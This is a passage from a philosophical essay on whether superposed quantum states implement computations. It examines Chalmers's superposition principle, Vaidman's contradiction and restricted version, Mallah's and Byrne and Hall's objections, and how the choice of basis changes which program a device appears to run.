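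The trouble is that far too many states pass the test. Any state that overlaps $|P(0)\rangle$ at the start will do, however small the overlap. The two-circuit device from the previous section shows how little this can mean. With the key up, it cycles from [0, 1] to [1, 1] to [1, 0] and back. Put an ideal quantum version of it in the state

$$|W\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\big(|01\rangle + |11\rangle + |10\rangle\big).$$

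Each step turns the first term into the second, the second into the third and the third into the first, so the device stays in the state $|W\rangle$ throughout. In the run that starts at [0, 1], the state does change, but its overlap with $|W\rangle$ is $1/\sqrt3$ at every step, so the device passes even though its own state never changes.

Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, uses energy eigenstates to argue that a state does not implement a computation just because it overlaps with a state that does. An energy eigenstate changes over time only by a phase factor, which has no observable effect. It can overlap with a state that implements a conscious computation, but Mallah holds that it cannot implement any nontrivial computation itself.

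Projecting onto the moving state also leaves out transitions that didn't happen. If the machine had started in $|Q(0)\rangle$, with the input 10, its projection onto $|P(t)\rangle$ would always have been zero, so it would have had no substate. Putnam's labels for the rock had the same fault, because they matched one run and left out the other entries of the table.

### Projecting onto the registers

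The proof works better if we project onto fixed sets of register states. Let $x$ be a complete list of register values, with the key counted as one more register, and let $g(x)$ be the list that the program produces next. Many physical states share the same $x$, because they can differ in the heat in the casing and the air around it. Let $|\Psi_x\rangle$ be the projection of $|\Psi\rangle$ onto the states whose registers hold $x$, so that $|\Psi\rangle$ is the sum of these projections over all $x$.

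The condition is that one step of the machine, $U$, turns every state whose registers read $x$ into a state whose registers read $g(x)$. An ordinary computer that works properly behaves this way when it starts with definite register values. By linearity,

$$U|\Psi\rangle = \sum_x U|\Psi_x\rangle ,$$

and each $U|\Psi_x\rangle$ has registers reading $g(x)$. The part of the new state whose registers read $y$ is therefore the sum of $U|\Psi_x\rangle$ over all the lists $x$ that lead to $y$.

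If two lists lead to the same $y$, their contributions might be expected to cancel. They can't. The parts $|\Psi_x\rangle$ are orthogonal because they have different register values, and unitary evolution keeps them orthogonal and preserves their lengths. By Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths add:

$$\big\|(U\Psi)_y\big\|^2 = \sum_{x:\,g(x)=y} \big\|\Psi_x\big\|^2 .$$

No term on the right is negative, so if the superposition contains a part with registers $x$, then one step later it contains a part with registers $g(x)$. The same argument applies to every later step.

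With the key up, for instance, the two-circuit device goes from $a|01\rangle + b|00\rangle$ to $a|11\rangle + b|00\rangle$, with each term following its own row of the table. In the machine that squares 5 and −5, two orthogonal terms both lead to a display of 25. If each began with a squared length of one half, the part of the final state displaying 25 has a squared length of 1.

This repairs the step that Mallah criticised. When no two lists lead to the same result, projecting onto $x$ and then taking a step gives the same state as taking the step and then projecting onto $g(x)$. When several lists lead to the same result, this holds if we project onto the whole group instead of a single list. The repair also covers transitions that didn't occur, because the condition applies to every list $x$, including lists that aren't in the superposition.

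The condition is hard to meet if "every state" means literally every state, because a machine's registers can read $x$ while a wire is cut or the power is off. One has to restrict the condition to states of a working machine, require each step to lead from working states to working states, and consider only superpositions of such states. Steps that merge different lists must also store the discarded information somewhere. A quantum gate that turns one definite register value into a superposition violates the condition outright, and contributions from different terms can then cancel.

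A step in an imperfect machine may also occasionally send a small part of one term to the wrong register values, where it can cancel another term that is equally small. So for such a machine, the derivation holds only for terms whose amplitude is large compared with the errors.

A wave can still meet the condition well enough to compute. Mallah gives the example of a computer made of colliding billiard balls, with wave packets in place of the balls. If the wavelength is short enough, the packets bounce like balls long enough to finish the calculation before spreading and interference disrupt this motion.

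### One machine in two formal states

The derivation shows that the terms keep following the program, but not yet that the superposed machine implements the program. In the state $a|01\rangle + b|10\rangle$, the projections onto $A = 0$ and $A = 1$ are both nonzero, so by Chalmers's definition of S', part $A$ is in both formal states at once. But the definition of implementation allows each part only one value at a time.

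Mallah treats this as a reason to reject the simple projection rule. A classical bit can't be both 0 and 1, so no acceptable mapping may assign it both values. He suggests one mapping that could work, in which the bit is 0 if the state overlaps $|0\rangle$ more than $|1\rangle$, is 1 if the reverse holds, and has no value if the overlaps are equal. Under this mapping, a machine that squares 5 with amplitude $\sqrt3/2$ and 10 with amplitude $1/2$ would be squaring only 5. In the state $|R_+\rangle$, where the amplitudes are equal, any bit that differs between the runs would have no value. Adding $|Q\rangle$ to $|P\rangle$ would therefore ruin the original computation, contrary to OPUS.

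If this were the only permitted mapping, the Everett interpretation would fail, because someone who saw the less probable result of an experiment would not exist. Mallah allows more elaborate mappings. In his worked example, the mapping selects the terms in which a distant part of the surroundings is in a given state, then checks which brain state dominates among them. A different mapping can use a different state of the surroundings.

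The particle that determined which key was pressed can play this role for Vaidman's computer. One mapping uses only the terms in which the particle is up, where every register has a definite value and the machine squares 5. Another uses only the terms in which the particle is down, where the machine squares 10. Neither mapping assigns two values to a bit, and both runs count as implemented.

One could say that the whole machine implements each run under its own mapping, much as a desktop computer runs several programs at once. But a text editor and a clock program are different automata, while here a single automaton, the squaring program, is in two states at the same time. Chalmers had suggested ascribing a mind to the pair of system and automaton. That pair is the same for both runs, so we can't use it to distinguish the subject who sees 5 from the subject who sees 10. We also have to specify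 the mapping or the term of the superposition.

It seems simpler to say that each term implements its own run. The definition of implementation can then stay the same, since each term has one list of register values and follows the rules. But OPUS becomes a weaker claim, because it now attributes the computation only to part of the superposed machine's state, not to the whole machine. We also have to specify which parts of a state count. This matters for the state $|W\rangle$, because dividing it by register values gives three runs, each one step behind the next, in a device that never changes. An Everettian who counts every term will find three computations there, while Mallah will find none.

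A further difficulty is that implementation also depends on transitions that didn't happen. To implement the squaring program, the term $|P\rangle$ must be such that it would have gone on to 100 if it had started with the input 10. In $|R_-\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|P\rangle - |Q\rangle)$, replacing $|P\rangle$ with $|Q\rangle$ leaves $|Q\rangle - |Q\rangle$, which is zero and so not a possible state. The replacement makes sense once the particle is included, because $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|\text{up}\rangle|Q\rangle - |\text{down}\rangle|Q\rangle)$ is a possible state. This fits Mallah's requirement that the states standing for alternative formal states should generally decohere from the actual one, since otherwise the device behaves as a quantum computer. Chalmers also proposed a repair based on decoherence, suggesting that OPUS might hold for decoherent superpositions though not for superpositions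 in general.

### Entangled states as tables

A more radical proposal is that superposition physically supplies the unrealised transitions. *Entangled states considered as physical representations of classical algorithms* (Mitra 2018, dating from 2010) starts from the old worry that whether a system computes depends on what it would have done with inputs it never received. Suppose three processors simulate a person, one in a white room and two in identical black rooms. The person's probability of being in a black room seems to be 2/3. Then one of the black-room processors is replaced with a dummy that copies the other's states. If copying isn't computing, the probability should drop to 1/2. Yet the processor and the dummy go through the same states, and differ only in what they would have done with another input.

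Mitra's diagnosis is that the momentary state of a classical deterministic system contains no information about the laws it follows. A quantum state can contain some. He writes the state of a machine and its surroundings as

$$|\psi\rangle = \sum_b |b\rangle\,|E(b)\rangle ,$$

where $b$ is a string of bits giving the machine's computational state and $|E(b)\rangle$ is the matching state of everything else. The surroundings hold a record of the machine's history, so each term pairs a present state with what led to it. The whole sum can then be read as a table of inputs and outputs.

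For the two-circuit device with the key up, the complete table would be the state

$$\tfrac12\big(|00\rangle|00\rangle + |01\rangle|11\rangle + |10\rangle|01\rangle + |11\rangle|10\rangle\big),$$

where the first label in each term is a record of the old values and the second gives the new ones. All four transitions are present at once, and none of them is merely hypothetical.

Mitra assumes that one definite experience is compatible with an astronomical number of computational states, because people are aware of patterns, not their details. An observer then corresponds to a sum of many terms in the superposition. He concedes that this sum only partly specifies the observer's algorithm, since it includes only states that fit what the observer is aware of. One objection is that a machine could inspect its own parts and find out which term it is in. Mitra replies that the machine lacks the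 memory to store its own exact state.

Chalmers holds that one term is enough for a subject and that the other terms are irrelevant to it, whereas Mitra holds that the other terms help determine the subject's algorithm. If Mitra is right, a machine in the single configuration $|P\rangle$ would provide no table, and we would need to explain how a computation could survive without superposition.

The proposal has a weakness that a pair of quantum bits brings out. Mitra reads the state $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)$ as the statement that the second bit equals the first. By the same method $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|01\rangle + |10\rangle)$ states that the second bit is the opposite of the first. But

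$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|01\rangle + |10\rangle\big) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|{+}{+}\rangle - |{-}{-}\rangle\big),$$

and in the basis of $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$ the two entries are the same. One state gives two different tables. Mitra avoids the ambiguity by using the states that decoherence selects. Those states depend on how the machine interacts with its surroundings, and hence on the laws of evolution. He goes on to argue that such laws are redundant and that only algorithms exist, which seems to throw away what fixed the table in the first place.

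### The minds Chalmers does not exclude

Chalmers claims that a superposed brain produces at least the subjects that each term of the superposition would have produced alone. He says that "perhaps" there are others too. There might be minds associated with other ways of dividing the state, and one large superposed mind associated with the whole. He finds it hard to see how their existence would be a problem.

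If there are superposed minds, a person may wonder why their own mind is not one of them. Chalmers compares this to wondering why one is not a mouse. Mouse minds exist, and a person's mind happens not to be one. People also should not expect to remember superposed experiences, because the theory predicts that an ordinary subject remembers only definite observations and has no direct access to the rest of the superposition.

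He also doubts that the extra minds would be coherent enough to count as persons. Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle had argued that a complex system decoheres along certain lines, and Chalmers suggests that coherent thought may occur only in terms of this "natural" division. His draft of the chapter, *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, has "preferred" in quotation marks where the book has "natural", but he says in both that his argument needs no preferred basis.

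The mouse comparison addresses strange minds in superposed brains, but it helps less with ordinary minds in machines that nobody would call superposed. The state $|P\rangle$ is a sum of $|R_+\rangle$ and $|R_-\rangle$, and $|R_+\rangle$ contains the squaring of 10. If OPUS applies to $|R_+\rangle$, then a machine with only the first key pressed is squaring 10 as well as 5. A digital mind shown only the numeral 5 would then share its computer with another mind that clearly sees a 10.

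## The contradiction that follows if the principle is unrestricted

Chalmers could perhaps accept one surplus mind in a digital mind's computer. But using OPUS repeatedly yields far more than one, because the principle applies to every state. In *Chalmers on Consciousness and Quantum Mechanics*, Byrne and Hall rejected both Chalmers's argument and every Everett-style interpretation. According to Vaidman, they rejected Chalmers's approach because they read OPUS in this unrestricted way and found that it leads to a contradiction. Vaidman derives a somewhat different contradiction in two steps.

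### Squaring 5 in a machine that squares 10

Vaidman begins with a machine in the state $|P\rangle$, which squares 5. The state $|R_+\rangle$ is a superposition of $|P\rangle$ with the orthogonal state $|Q\rangle$, so by OPUS a machine in the state $|R_+\rangle$ also squares 5. This is the result Chalmers wanted. But $|R_+\rangle$ is itself a complete physical state that now counts as squaring 5, and $|R_-\rangle$ is orthogonal to it. OPUS therefore applies again, and a machine in the normalised difference of the two states must square 5 as well. That difference is

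$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|R_+\rangle - |R_-\rangle\big) = \tfrac12\big[(|P\rangle + |Q\rangle) - (|P\rangle - |Q\rangle)\big] = |Q\rangle .$$

A machine in the state $|Q\rangle$ is squaring 10. Someone pressed the second key, the registers hold the values for 10, and the display will show 100.

The first step works because $|R_+\rangle$ has a component along $|P\rangle$, and the second because $|Q\rangle$ has a component along $|R_+\rangle$. It doesn't follow that $|Q\rangle$ has a component along $|P\rangle$. Similarly, an arrow pointing north-east has a northward component, and an arrow pointing east has a north-eastward component, but the eastward arrow has no northward component. In the equation, $|P\rangle$ appears once with weight $+\tfrac12$ and once with weight $-\tfrac12$, so the two terms cancel, yet OPUS still implies that 5 is being squared.

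Vaidman's contradiction concerns a particular run of the squaring program. A defender of Chalmers could reply that the same machine implements the program itself in both $|P\rangle$ and $|Q\rangle$, because implementing an automaton means satisfying its whole table, including the entries for inputs nobody supplied. But experience also depends on the run, since two systems share an organization only if they are in corresponding states. The reply therefore doesn't help with a digital mind that sees a 5. It also fails for the program itself if the machine doesn't work at all in the second state.

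### Every state implements everything

Let $|A\rangle$ be any state in which a system implements a computation, and let $|B\rangle$ be any other state of the same system. If the two overlap, $|B\rangle$ is already a superposition of $|A\rangle$ with an orthogonal state, and one application of OPUS is enough. If they don't overlap, choose any two nonzero real numbers $a$ and $b$ with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$ and define

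$$|M\rangle = a|A\rangle + b|B\rangle, \qquad |N\rangle = -b|A\rangle + a|B\rangle .$$

These states are orthogonal, and

$$b|M\rangle + a|N\rangle = |B\rangle .$$

The first application of OPUS goes from $|A\rangle$ to $|M\rangle$, and the second goes from $|M\rangle$ to $|B\rangle$. If $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.8$, for example, then $|M\rangle$ is $0.6|A\rangle + 0.8|B\rangle$, and $|B\rangle$ is $0.8|M\rangle + 0.6|N\rangle$. The amplitude $a$ could also be one in a million. Because the states evolve linearly, these relations hold throughout the run.

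Applying the principle twice therefore leads from any state to any other, so every state of a system implements every computation that any of its states implements. Suppose $|B\rangle$ is a state in which the computer's atoms form a heap of dust. If OPUS is true, the heap squares 5 and runs every other program that those atoms could run in any arrangement.

Organizational invariance extends this result to experience. The atoms of a brain would give rise to every experience that any arrangement of them could produce, whether the brain was awake, asleep or dead. Such a theory can't explain why someone sees a pointer at a particular mark, because it predicts the same collection of subjects wherever the pointer is.

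Chalmers can't treat this as a surprising truth about superposition, because he rejected Putnam's claim about rocks to keep computation useful as a basis for a theory of mind. Mallah argues in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* that if virtually any system implements any computation, we can no longer characterise systems by the computations they implement. He is discussing unrestricted mappings between physical and formal states, but unrestricted OPUS has the same effect. A stricter definition of implementation wouldn't remove the problem, because as long as one state of the system met the definition, OPUS would extend the computation to all the others.

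The problem is worse because the tails of quantum waves make the states behind different experiences overlap slightly. Vaidman neglects these tiny overlaps, but OPUS applies at any amplitude. If $|P\rangle$ and $|Q\rangle$ overlap by one part in a billion billion, $|Q\rangle$ is a superposition of $|P\rangle$ with an orthogonal state, and a single application of OPUS makes $|Q\rangle$ square 5. Chalmers can't easily dismiss such a term as too small to count. He objects to the collapse theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber because it leaves small terms behind, and he finds it hard to see why a superposition with a small amplitude is more acceptable than one with a large amplitude.

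### Whether the projection rule blocks the second step

Chalmers's proof uses a projection to find the original computation in the superposed machine. Projecting $|Q\rangle$ onto $|P\rangle$ gives zero, so this method does not find the squaring of 5 in a machine that squares 10. One might therefore expect the projection to prevent the contradiction.

But the second application of OPUS starts from a machine in the state $|R_+\rangle$, not $|P\rangle$. The proof therefore tells us to project $|Q\rangle$ onto $|R_+\rangle$ and ask whether the result is in one of the substates already defined for $|R_+\rangle$. To answer that, we project again, this time onto $|P\rangle$. If we project onto the states as they change over time, the two operations give

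$$|Q(t)\rangle \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}|R_+(t)\rangle \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac12|P(t)\rangle$$

at every moment. The result passes through all the stages of squaring 5, although the machine is squaring 10. On this reading, the projection rule permits the second step.

The projection onto $|R_+\rangle$ is only a step in a calculation and doesn't change Vaidman's computer, so its result gives no reason to think that the machine was squaring 5. In the physical parallel with polarised light, a diagonal filter does change the light that passes through it. A horizontal filter blocks vertically polarised light completely, but putting an ideal diagonal filter in front of it lets a quarter of the light through.

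Projecting onto fixed register values blocks the second step. The state $|R_+\rangle$ has a part whose registers hold the values for 5, but $|Q\rangle$ has no such part, and no series of register projections can restore it. The version of the proof that uses register values therefore establishes less than OPUS, because it covers only superpositions that contain a part with the right register values, not every superposition built from a state that counts as implementing the run. It also treats register values as special, which Chalmers had not argued for.

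### Vaidman's restriction

Vaidman's modified principle, OPUS', applies only if the starting state "is not a superposition". A machine in the state $|P\rangle$ squares 5, so a machine in $|R_+\rangle$ does too, but the principle can't be applied again from $|R_+\rangle$ because that state is a superposition. One run therefore takes place in $|P\rangle$, the other in $|Q\rangle$, and both in $|R_+\rangle$ and $|R_-\rangle$.

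The restriction makes sense only with a preferred basis. Otherwise, someone could take $|R_+\rangle$ and $|R_-\rangle$ as the simple states and apply OPUS' with the original states as superpositions of them. Vaidman reports that Byrne and Hall considered essentially this version of OPUS and rejected it because they took Chalmers to deny that there is a preferred basis. He agrees that without one, there is no distinction between superpositions and other states.

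The restriction also needs to be stated more exactly. If "not a superposition" meant that every particle had a definite position, OPUS' would apply to no real machine, because a computer's complete state includes the electrons in its atoms, which do not have definite positions. Vaidman's description of his computer suggests defining superposition relative to the register basis instead.

OPUS' must require the wiring, the power supply and anything else that affects the machine's transitions to be definite, as well as the registers. Suppose it required only definite registers. Let $|A\rangle$ be a working machine and $|B\rangle$ the same machine with the same register values but with a wire cut. Every register has a definite value in the superposition $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|A\rangle + |B\rangle)$, so the superposition would be a permitted starting state. Applying OPUS' once would lead from $|A\rangle$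 to the superposition, and applying it again would lead from the superposition to $|B\rangle$, so the broken machine would be running the program.

Small overlaps are a problem here too. If $|P\rangle$ and $|Q\rangle$ both counted as non-superpositions but overlapped slightly, OPUS' would still make $|Q\rangle$ square 5 in a single step. Vaidman's repair therefore depends on his assumption that the tails can be neglected. It requires either exactly orthogonal alternatives or a minimum amplitude below which a term doesn't count.

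### Whether Chalmers meant the restricted principle

Vaidman thinks Chalmers may have meant OPUS' all along, partly because of how *The Conscious Mind* words the superposition principle. The principle concerns a physical state P that gives rise to "an associated" phenomenal state E, and Vaidman takes the word "an" to hint that only one experience corresponds to P. The state $|R_+\rangle$ of a digital mind's computer would correspond to two experiences, so the principle wouldn't apply to it.

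Vaidman also cites Chalmers's complaint that Everett's way of counting observers needs a theory of consciousness to support it. He concludes that Chalmers denies only that the mathematics of quantum mechanics supplies a preferred basis. On this reading, the basis comes from the theory of consciousness.

Some of what Chalmers wrote fits this interpretation. He objects that Everett's reliance on a preferred basis goes beyond what the Schrödinger equation provides, which leaves room for another source. But the word "associated" is weak evidence, since it may only mean that E is the experience that goes with P. Chalmers also says that his version predicts subjects with definite experiences "without any need to postulate a preferred basis". He allows for minds in other decompositions too, which is hard to reconcile with a principle restricted to states with a single experience.

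Vaidman's 2000 text attributes the wording of OPUS' to page 350 of Chalmers's book, but the words "which is not a superposition" do not appear on that page. Vaidman prints the same principle without the page reference in *Probability and the Many Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory*. He adds that he had recently learned that Chalmers partly accepts Byrne and Hall's criticism, and that his own reading might therefore differ from Chalmers's original proposal. OPUS' is better understood as Vaidman's repair than as an interpretation of the book.

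The repair weakens Chalmers's case for the Everett interpretation. Neither the Schrödinger equation nor organizational invariance specifies a basis, so if he has to add one, he also needs independent support for it.

Vaidman suggests that "the concept of experience itself" could define the basis. Chalmers infers which experiences occur from which computations occur, so his argument would be circular if the computations depended on the basis and only experience fixed it. The proposal also doesn't obviously define a basis for an ordinary calculator, which squares numbers but presumably experiences nothing.

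Vaidman partly concedes this. He says that treating the calculation as a guide to experience already relies on our own experience, and he suspects that the grounds Chalmers calls independent rely on it more than Chalmers's readers might think. He also says that Byrne and Hall's criticism is valid if Chalmers meant to work out what the world is like from the Schrödinger equation alone. He replies that Chalmers openly adds psychophysical principles, which are laws connecting physical states with experiences. Chalmers does add them, but they still don't specify a basis.

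### The needle that points nowhere

Byrne and Hall also raise an objection that Vaidman calls their main difficulty with combining OPUS and organizational invariance. Suppose someone reads a voltmeter whose needle is in a superposition of several positions. Chalmers's theory predicts a subject who seems to see the needle at 10. But without a preferred basis, the needle isn't at 10 or anywhere else, so the subject is mistaken. The same would be true of nearly everything people see, so Byrne and Hall conclude that perceptual experience would be "(more or less) entirely illusory".

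This result would be uncomfortable for any physical theory, because the evidence for quantum mechanics consists of readings like this one. Chalmers's description of the Everett interpretation comes close to what Byrne and Hall say. He writes that, strictly speaking, it is not objectively true that the pointer points up or down, and that the worlds in which pointers have definite positions are only in the minds of subjects. Elsewhere in the chapter he criticises collapse theories and Bohm's theory for making the world look like the work of Descartes's evil demon, because they lead us to believe the world is one way when it is really another. Byrne and Hall's objection is a similar complaint about his own view.

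Vaidman answers that if there is a preferred basis, the needle does point to 10, and it points to other values in parallel worlds. The subject who sees 10 is then right about their own world. Chalmers can say something similar without mentioning parallel worlds, because he follows Everett in treating a pointer's position as relative to an observer. But a superposed needle also has a state relative to a superposed observer. To say that the ordinary observer is right about the needle, Chalmers has to explain why the ordinary way of dividing the state describes what is there, which is again the preferred-basis problem.

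### What Chalmers concedes

Chalmers replied to Byrne and Hall on the web page where he acknowledged the error Mallah had found in his proof. He admitted he was wrong and gave up OPUS as a claim about superpositions in general.

Chalmers still hoped to derive the Everett interpretation's observers from a theory of consciousness. He proposed looking for a special class of superpositions, each with suitable projections, for which projecting before or after evolution gives the same result, or nearly the same. The terms of such a superposition would evolve more or less independently, as Everett's picture requires. He expected decoherence theory to help identify the class, but he had not worked out the details and asked readers for ideas. He stopped updating the page around 2005, though he wrote that he still stood by most of its replies.

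Chalmers also disputes Byrne and Hall's diagnosis of the absurd result. He says they blame a principle about causal relevance, which they trace to the question of preferred bases, and do not discuss the faulty step in his proof. Causal relevance matters because a system implements a computation only if being in one substate causes it to enter the next, and a substate defined by projection might not cause anything. Chalmers thinks that if he could repair the proof, the causal relevance he needs would follow, and the independent evolution of the superposition's terms would make one basis preferred in the only sense he needs.

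Vaidman's contradiction supports Chalmers on one point, because it requires only OPUS and the addition of states, with no premise about causes. But it also suggests that Chalmers's diagnosis is incomplete, because both steps of the contradiction still hold if we project onto the moving state $|P(t)\rangle$. The order of projection and evolution then makes no difference, since the overlap stays constant.

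Independent evolution doesn't single out a basis in an isolated computer either. By linearity, $|R_+\rangle$ and $|R_-\rangle$ each evolve as they would alone, as $|P\rangle$ and $|Q\rangle$ do. So the important part of Chalmers's proposal is the restriction to decoherent superpositions. If the surroundings record which key someone pressed, that record distinguishes $|P\rangle$ from $|Q\rangle$ but not $|R_+\rangle$ from $|R_-\rangle$. The second step of Vaidman's argument treats $|Q\rangle$ as a superposition of $|R_+\rangle$ and $|R_-\rangle$, which have no separate records in the surroundings, so the restricted principle would not apply.

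### The same states under different laws

Byrne and Hall's case against the Everett interpretation does not depend on OPUS. As Vaidman presents it, they observe that orthodox quantum mechanics, which includes collapse, and Everett's theory have the same possible states but different laws for how states change. A state in which an observer believes a measurement came out "up" in the orthodox theory need not involve that belief, or any belief, in Everett's theory. Similarly, an arrangement of pieces can be checkmate in chess and an ordinary position under other rules.

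Chalmers has a particular reason to take this argument seriously. On his account of computation, whether a pair of voltages stands for [0, 1] depends on which voltages would follow them, and that depends on the laws of nature. With different laws, the same voltages might implement a different automaton or none.

Vaidman accepts the general point but denies that it applies here. In the orthodox theory, large objects are never in superpositions of visibly different states, so it permits only a tiny part of the full set of states. For those states, the two theories have identical laws between measurements. In the orthodox theory, an observer who believes that the result was "up" will go on to write "up" in her lab book. An observer in the same state will do the same in Everett's theory, so Vaidman sees good reason to attribute the same belief to her.

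His answer is strong for a classical computer. If the machine starts with definite registers, receives definite inputs and doesn't amplify any quantum event, each entry in its table is the same under both sets of laws. The match is less complete for an observer who might later measure another particle. She would then write one result in the orthodox theory, but would be in a superposition of writing each result in Everett's. That difference might matter if the meaning of a state depends on everything that could follow it, though it seems a small reason to deny that she now believes "up".

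The philosopher David Wallace makes behaviour central to his version of the Everett interpretation. According to Mulder (2024), Wallace looks for patterns in the quantum state of the universe and identifies them with patterns known from classical mechanics. Something counts as a needle if it behaves approximately as a classical needle would. Different laws could therefore change which patterns count as needles, as Byrne and Hall's argument requires. The classical patterns appear when one writes the state in a basis that decoherence selects, so Wallace's approach also needs a preferred basis.

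Vaidman's comparison of the two theories also doesn't directly cover superpositions of observers. The orthodox theory doesn't allow an observer to be in a superposition of believing "up" and believing "down", so Everett can't take a meaning for such a state from it. Linearity ensures that each term leads to the appropriate entry in the lab book, but we still need OPUS' or a similar principle to conclude that each term contains someone with a belief.

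Vaidman says that Everettians usually just postulate this connection between states and experiences. They can do so without accepting OPUS, so the contradiction does not refute their view. Chalmers can't simply postulate the connection, because he wanted an account of observers with independent support. Vaidman finds Everett's theory less satisfactory philosophically, but he would still prefer it even if nobody could derive the connection, because it avoids randomness and action at a distance. Byrne and Hall also object to the theory's treatment of probability, which is a separate dispute.

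## How the computation depends on the basis, and what could fix the basis

Vaidman's OPUS' needs a preferred basis, and Chalmers hoped that decoherence would supply one. Changing the basis only regrouped two runs of the same program in the squaring machine, but in other devices it can change which program the device seems to be running.

### Three cases

A NOT gate is an operation that flips a bit, turning $|0\rangle$ into $|1\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ into $|0\rangle$. Linearity then settles what it does to the sum and difference states:

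$$|+\rangle \to |+\rangle, \qquad |-\rangle \to -|-\rangle .$$

The minus sign multiplies the whole state, so it has no observable effect. The gate therefore flips a bit in the register basis and does nothing in the sum-and-difference basis. Another gate leaves $|0\rangle$ alone and turns $|1\rangle$ into $-|1\rangle$. It changes no register value but swaps $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$.

Both descriptions of the NOT gate are correct. Leaving out the factor $1/\sqrt2$, the state $|0\rangle$ is the sum of $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$, and the gate turns it into their difference, which is $|1\rangle$. The gate therefore changes the value in the $|0\rangle, |1\rangle$ basis, but in the $|+\rangle, |-\rangle$ basis it changes only the relative sign of the two terms.

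A controlled-NOT gate acts on two bits. It flips the right bit if the left bit is 1 and otherwise does nothing. Here is what it does in each basis, ignoring overall signs:

| Register basis: before | After | Sum-and-difference basis: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 0 | + + | + + |
| 0 1 | 0 1 | + − | − − |
| 1 0 | 1 1 | − + | − + |
| 1 1 | 1 0 | − − | + − |

In the register basis, the left bit never changes and it controls the right one. In the other basis, the right bit never changes and it controls the left one. To see why, start with the left bit in $|+\rangle$ and the right bit in $|-\rangle$. The left bit is a sum of $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. In the $|1\rangle$ term the gate flips the right bit, which turns $|-\rangle$ into $-|-\rangle$. The state becomes

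$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle - |1\rangle\big)|-\rangle = |-\rangle|-\rangle ,$$

so the left bit has changed from $|+\rangle$ to $|-\rangle$ and the right bit is as it was.

This is a problem for Chalmers because he defines functional organization by how each part's next state depends on the other parts. The gate has the same two parts in the same two places in both bases, so his requirement that parts occupy separate regions does not determine which part controls the other.

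The two-circuit device shows the effect on a whole program. With the key up, its rules are $A' = B$ and $B' = A \oplus B$. In an ideal quantum version, if we write 0 for $|+\rangle$ and 1 for $|-\rangle$, the rules in the sum-and-difference basis are

$$A' = A \oplus B, \qquad B' = A .$$

The device now goes from [0, 1] to [1, 0] to [1, 1] and back to [0, 1], which is the original cycle in reverse. Pressing the key only changes the sign of some states. So in one basis the device runs a program that responds to its key, and in the other it runs the program backwards and ignores the key.

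The third case is the energy basis, which consists of the energy eigenstates that Mallah used in his objection. Every isolated system has such a basis, and over a time $t$ each state in it changes only by a phase:

$$|E_n\rangle \to e^{-iE_n t/\hbar}\,|E_n\rangle .$$

In a superposition of energy states, the sizes of the amplitudes never change. If we defined a computer's formal states by its energy, it would never leave the state it started in, so it would compute nothing. For example, a suitable steady magnetic field flips a spin back and forth between $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$. The spin's energy states are $|+\rangle$ and $|-\rangle$, and in that basis the flipping is only a steady drift in the relative phase of the two terms.

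### What the requirement of separate regions rules out

Two isolated systems with the same energy levels evolve in the same way except for the names of their states. A suitable change of basis turns every possible history of one into a possible history of the other. If we could choose any basis and any way of dividing a system into parts, every isolated object with the same energy levels as an isolated computer would run the same programs as that computer.

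In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation of quantum mechanics needs more than Hilbert space*, the philosophers Hemmo and Shenker call the freedom to divide the world into parts in different ways factorisation-symmetry. (Hilbert space is the mathematical space of all a system's quantum states.) One could divide the world into an electron, a measuring device and an observer, or into the electron, the left half of the observer's brain together with a cubic metre of air, and everything else. They argue that nothing in the quantum state makes either division preferable.

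Chalmers's definition does favour one, because it places each part in its own region of space. This requirement also excludes $|R_+\rangle$ and $|R_-\rangle$ as formal states of the squaring machine. In binary, 5 is 0101 and 10 is 1010, so the two runs start with different values in all four digits of the input. The state $|R_+\rangle$ entangles those digits, so no list with one state per register can describe it. But the definition still lets us rotate the basis of each register separately, as in the examples above.

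That freedom is smaller than the examples suggest. The two-circuit device is easy to reinterpret because its rules use only addition. Squaring a number also requires multiplication, and multiplying two binary digits is the AND operation, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. A quantum version of AND keeps both inputs and flips a third bit if they are both 1. If the inputs are both $|+\rangle$ and the third bit is $|-\rangle$, the inputs end in the state

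$$\tfrac12\big(|{+}{+}\rangle + |{+}{-}\rangle + |{-}{+}\rangle - |{-}{-}\rangle\big),$$

which has no definite values in the sum-and-difference basis. A program that uses AND therefore doesn't become a different classical program in that basis. It stops being a classical program. This doesn't prove that the register basis is the only one in which a complicated machine computes, since some other choice might work for a particular circuit. It does mean that one can't turn an arbitrary program into another simply by rotating every bit.

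### The same freedom in a classical machine

Classical computers can also be described in more than one way. Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, start from Putnam's way of labelling an object's states. Labelling eight successive states alternately 1 and 0 gives 10101010, while labelling the first four 1 and the last four 0 gives 11110000. They connect this with statistical mechanics, where physicists group a system's exact states into classes whose members share a property, such as volume or the way energy is spread among the particles. The states can be grouped in infinitely many ways, and every exact state belongs to a class in each grouping.

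Chalmers would reject such loose labelling, but Hemmo and Shenker need only the weaker claim that some systems implement more than one computation under any of the usual definitions. Suppose a circuit has three voltage levels, and its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only a high voltage counts as 1, the circuit computes AND. If a medium voltage also counts as 1, it computes OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Each description is correct for every combination of inputs.

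Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, draws the stronger conclusion that a computer can't have unambiguous thoughts, even about a number. He argues that we decide by convention which computation a computer is performing, and that under other conventions it is equally performing other computations. Our convention seems objective, he says, because we tie it to the user interface.

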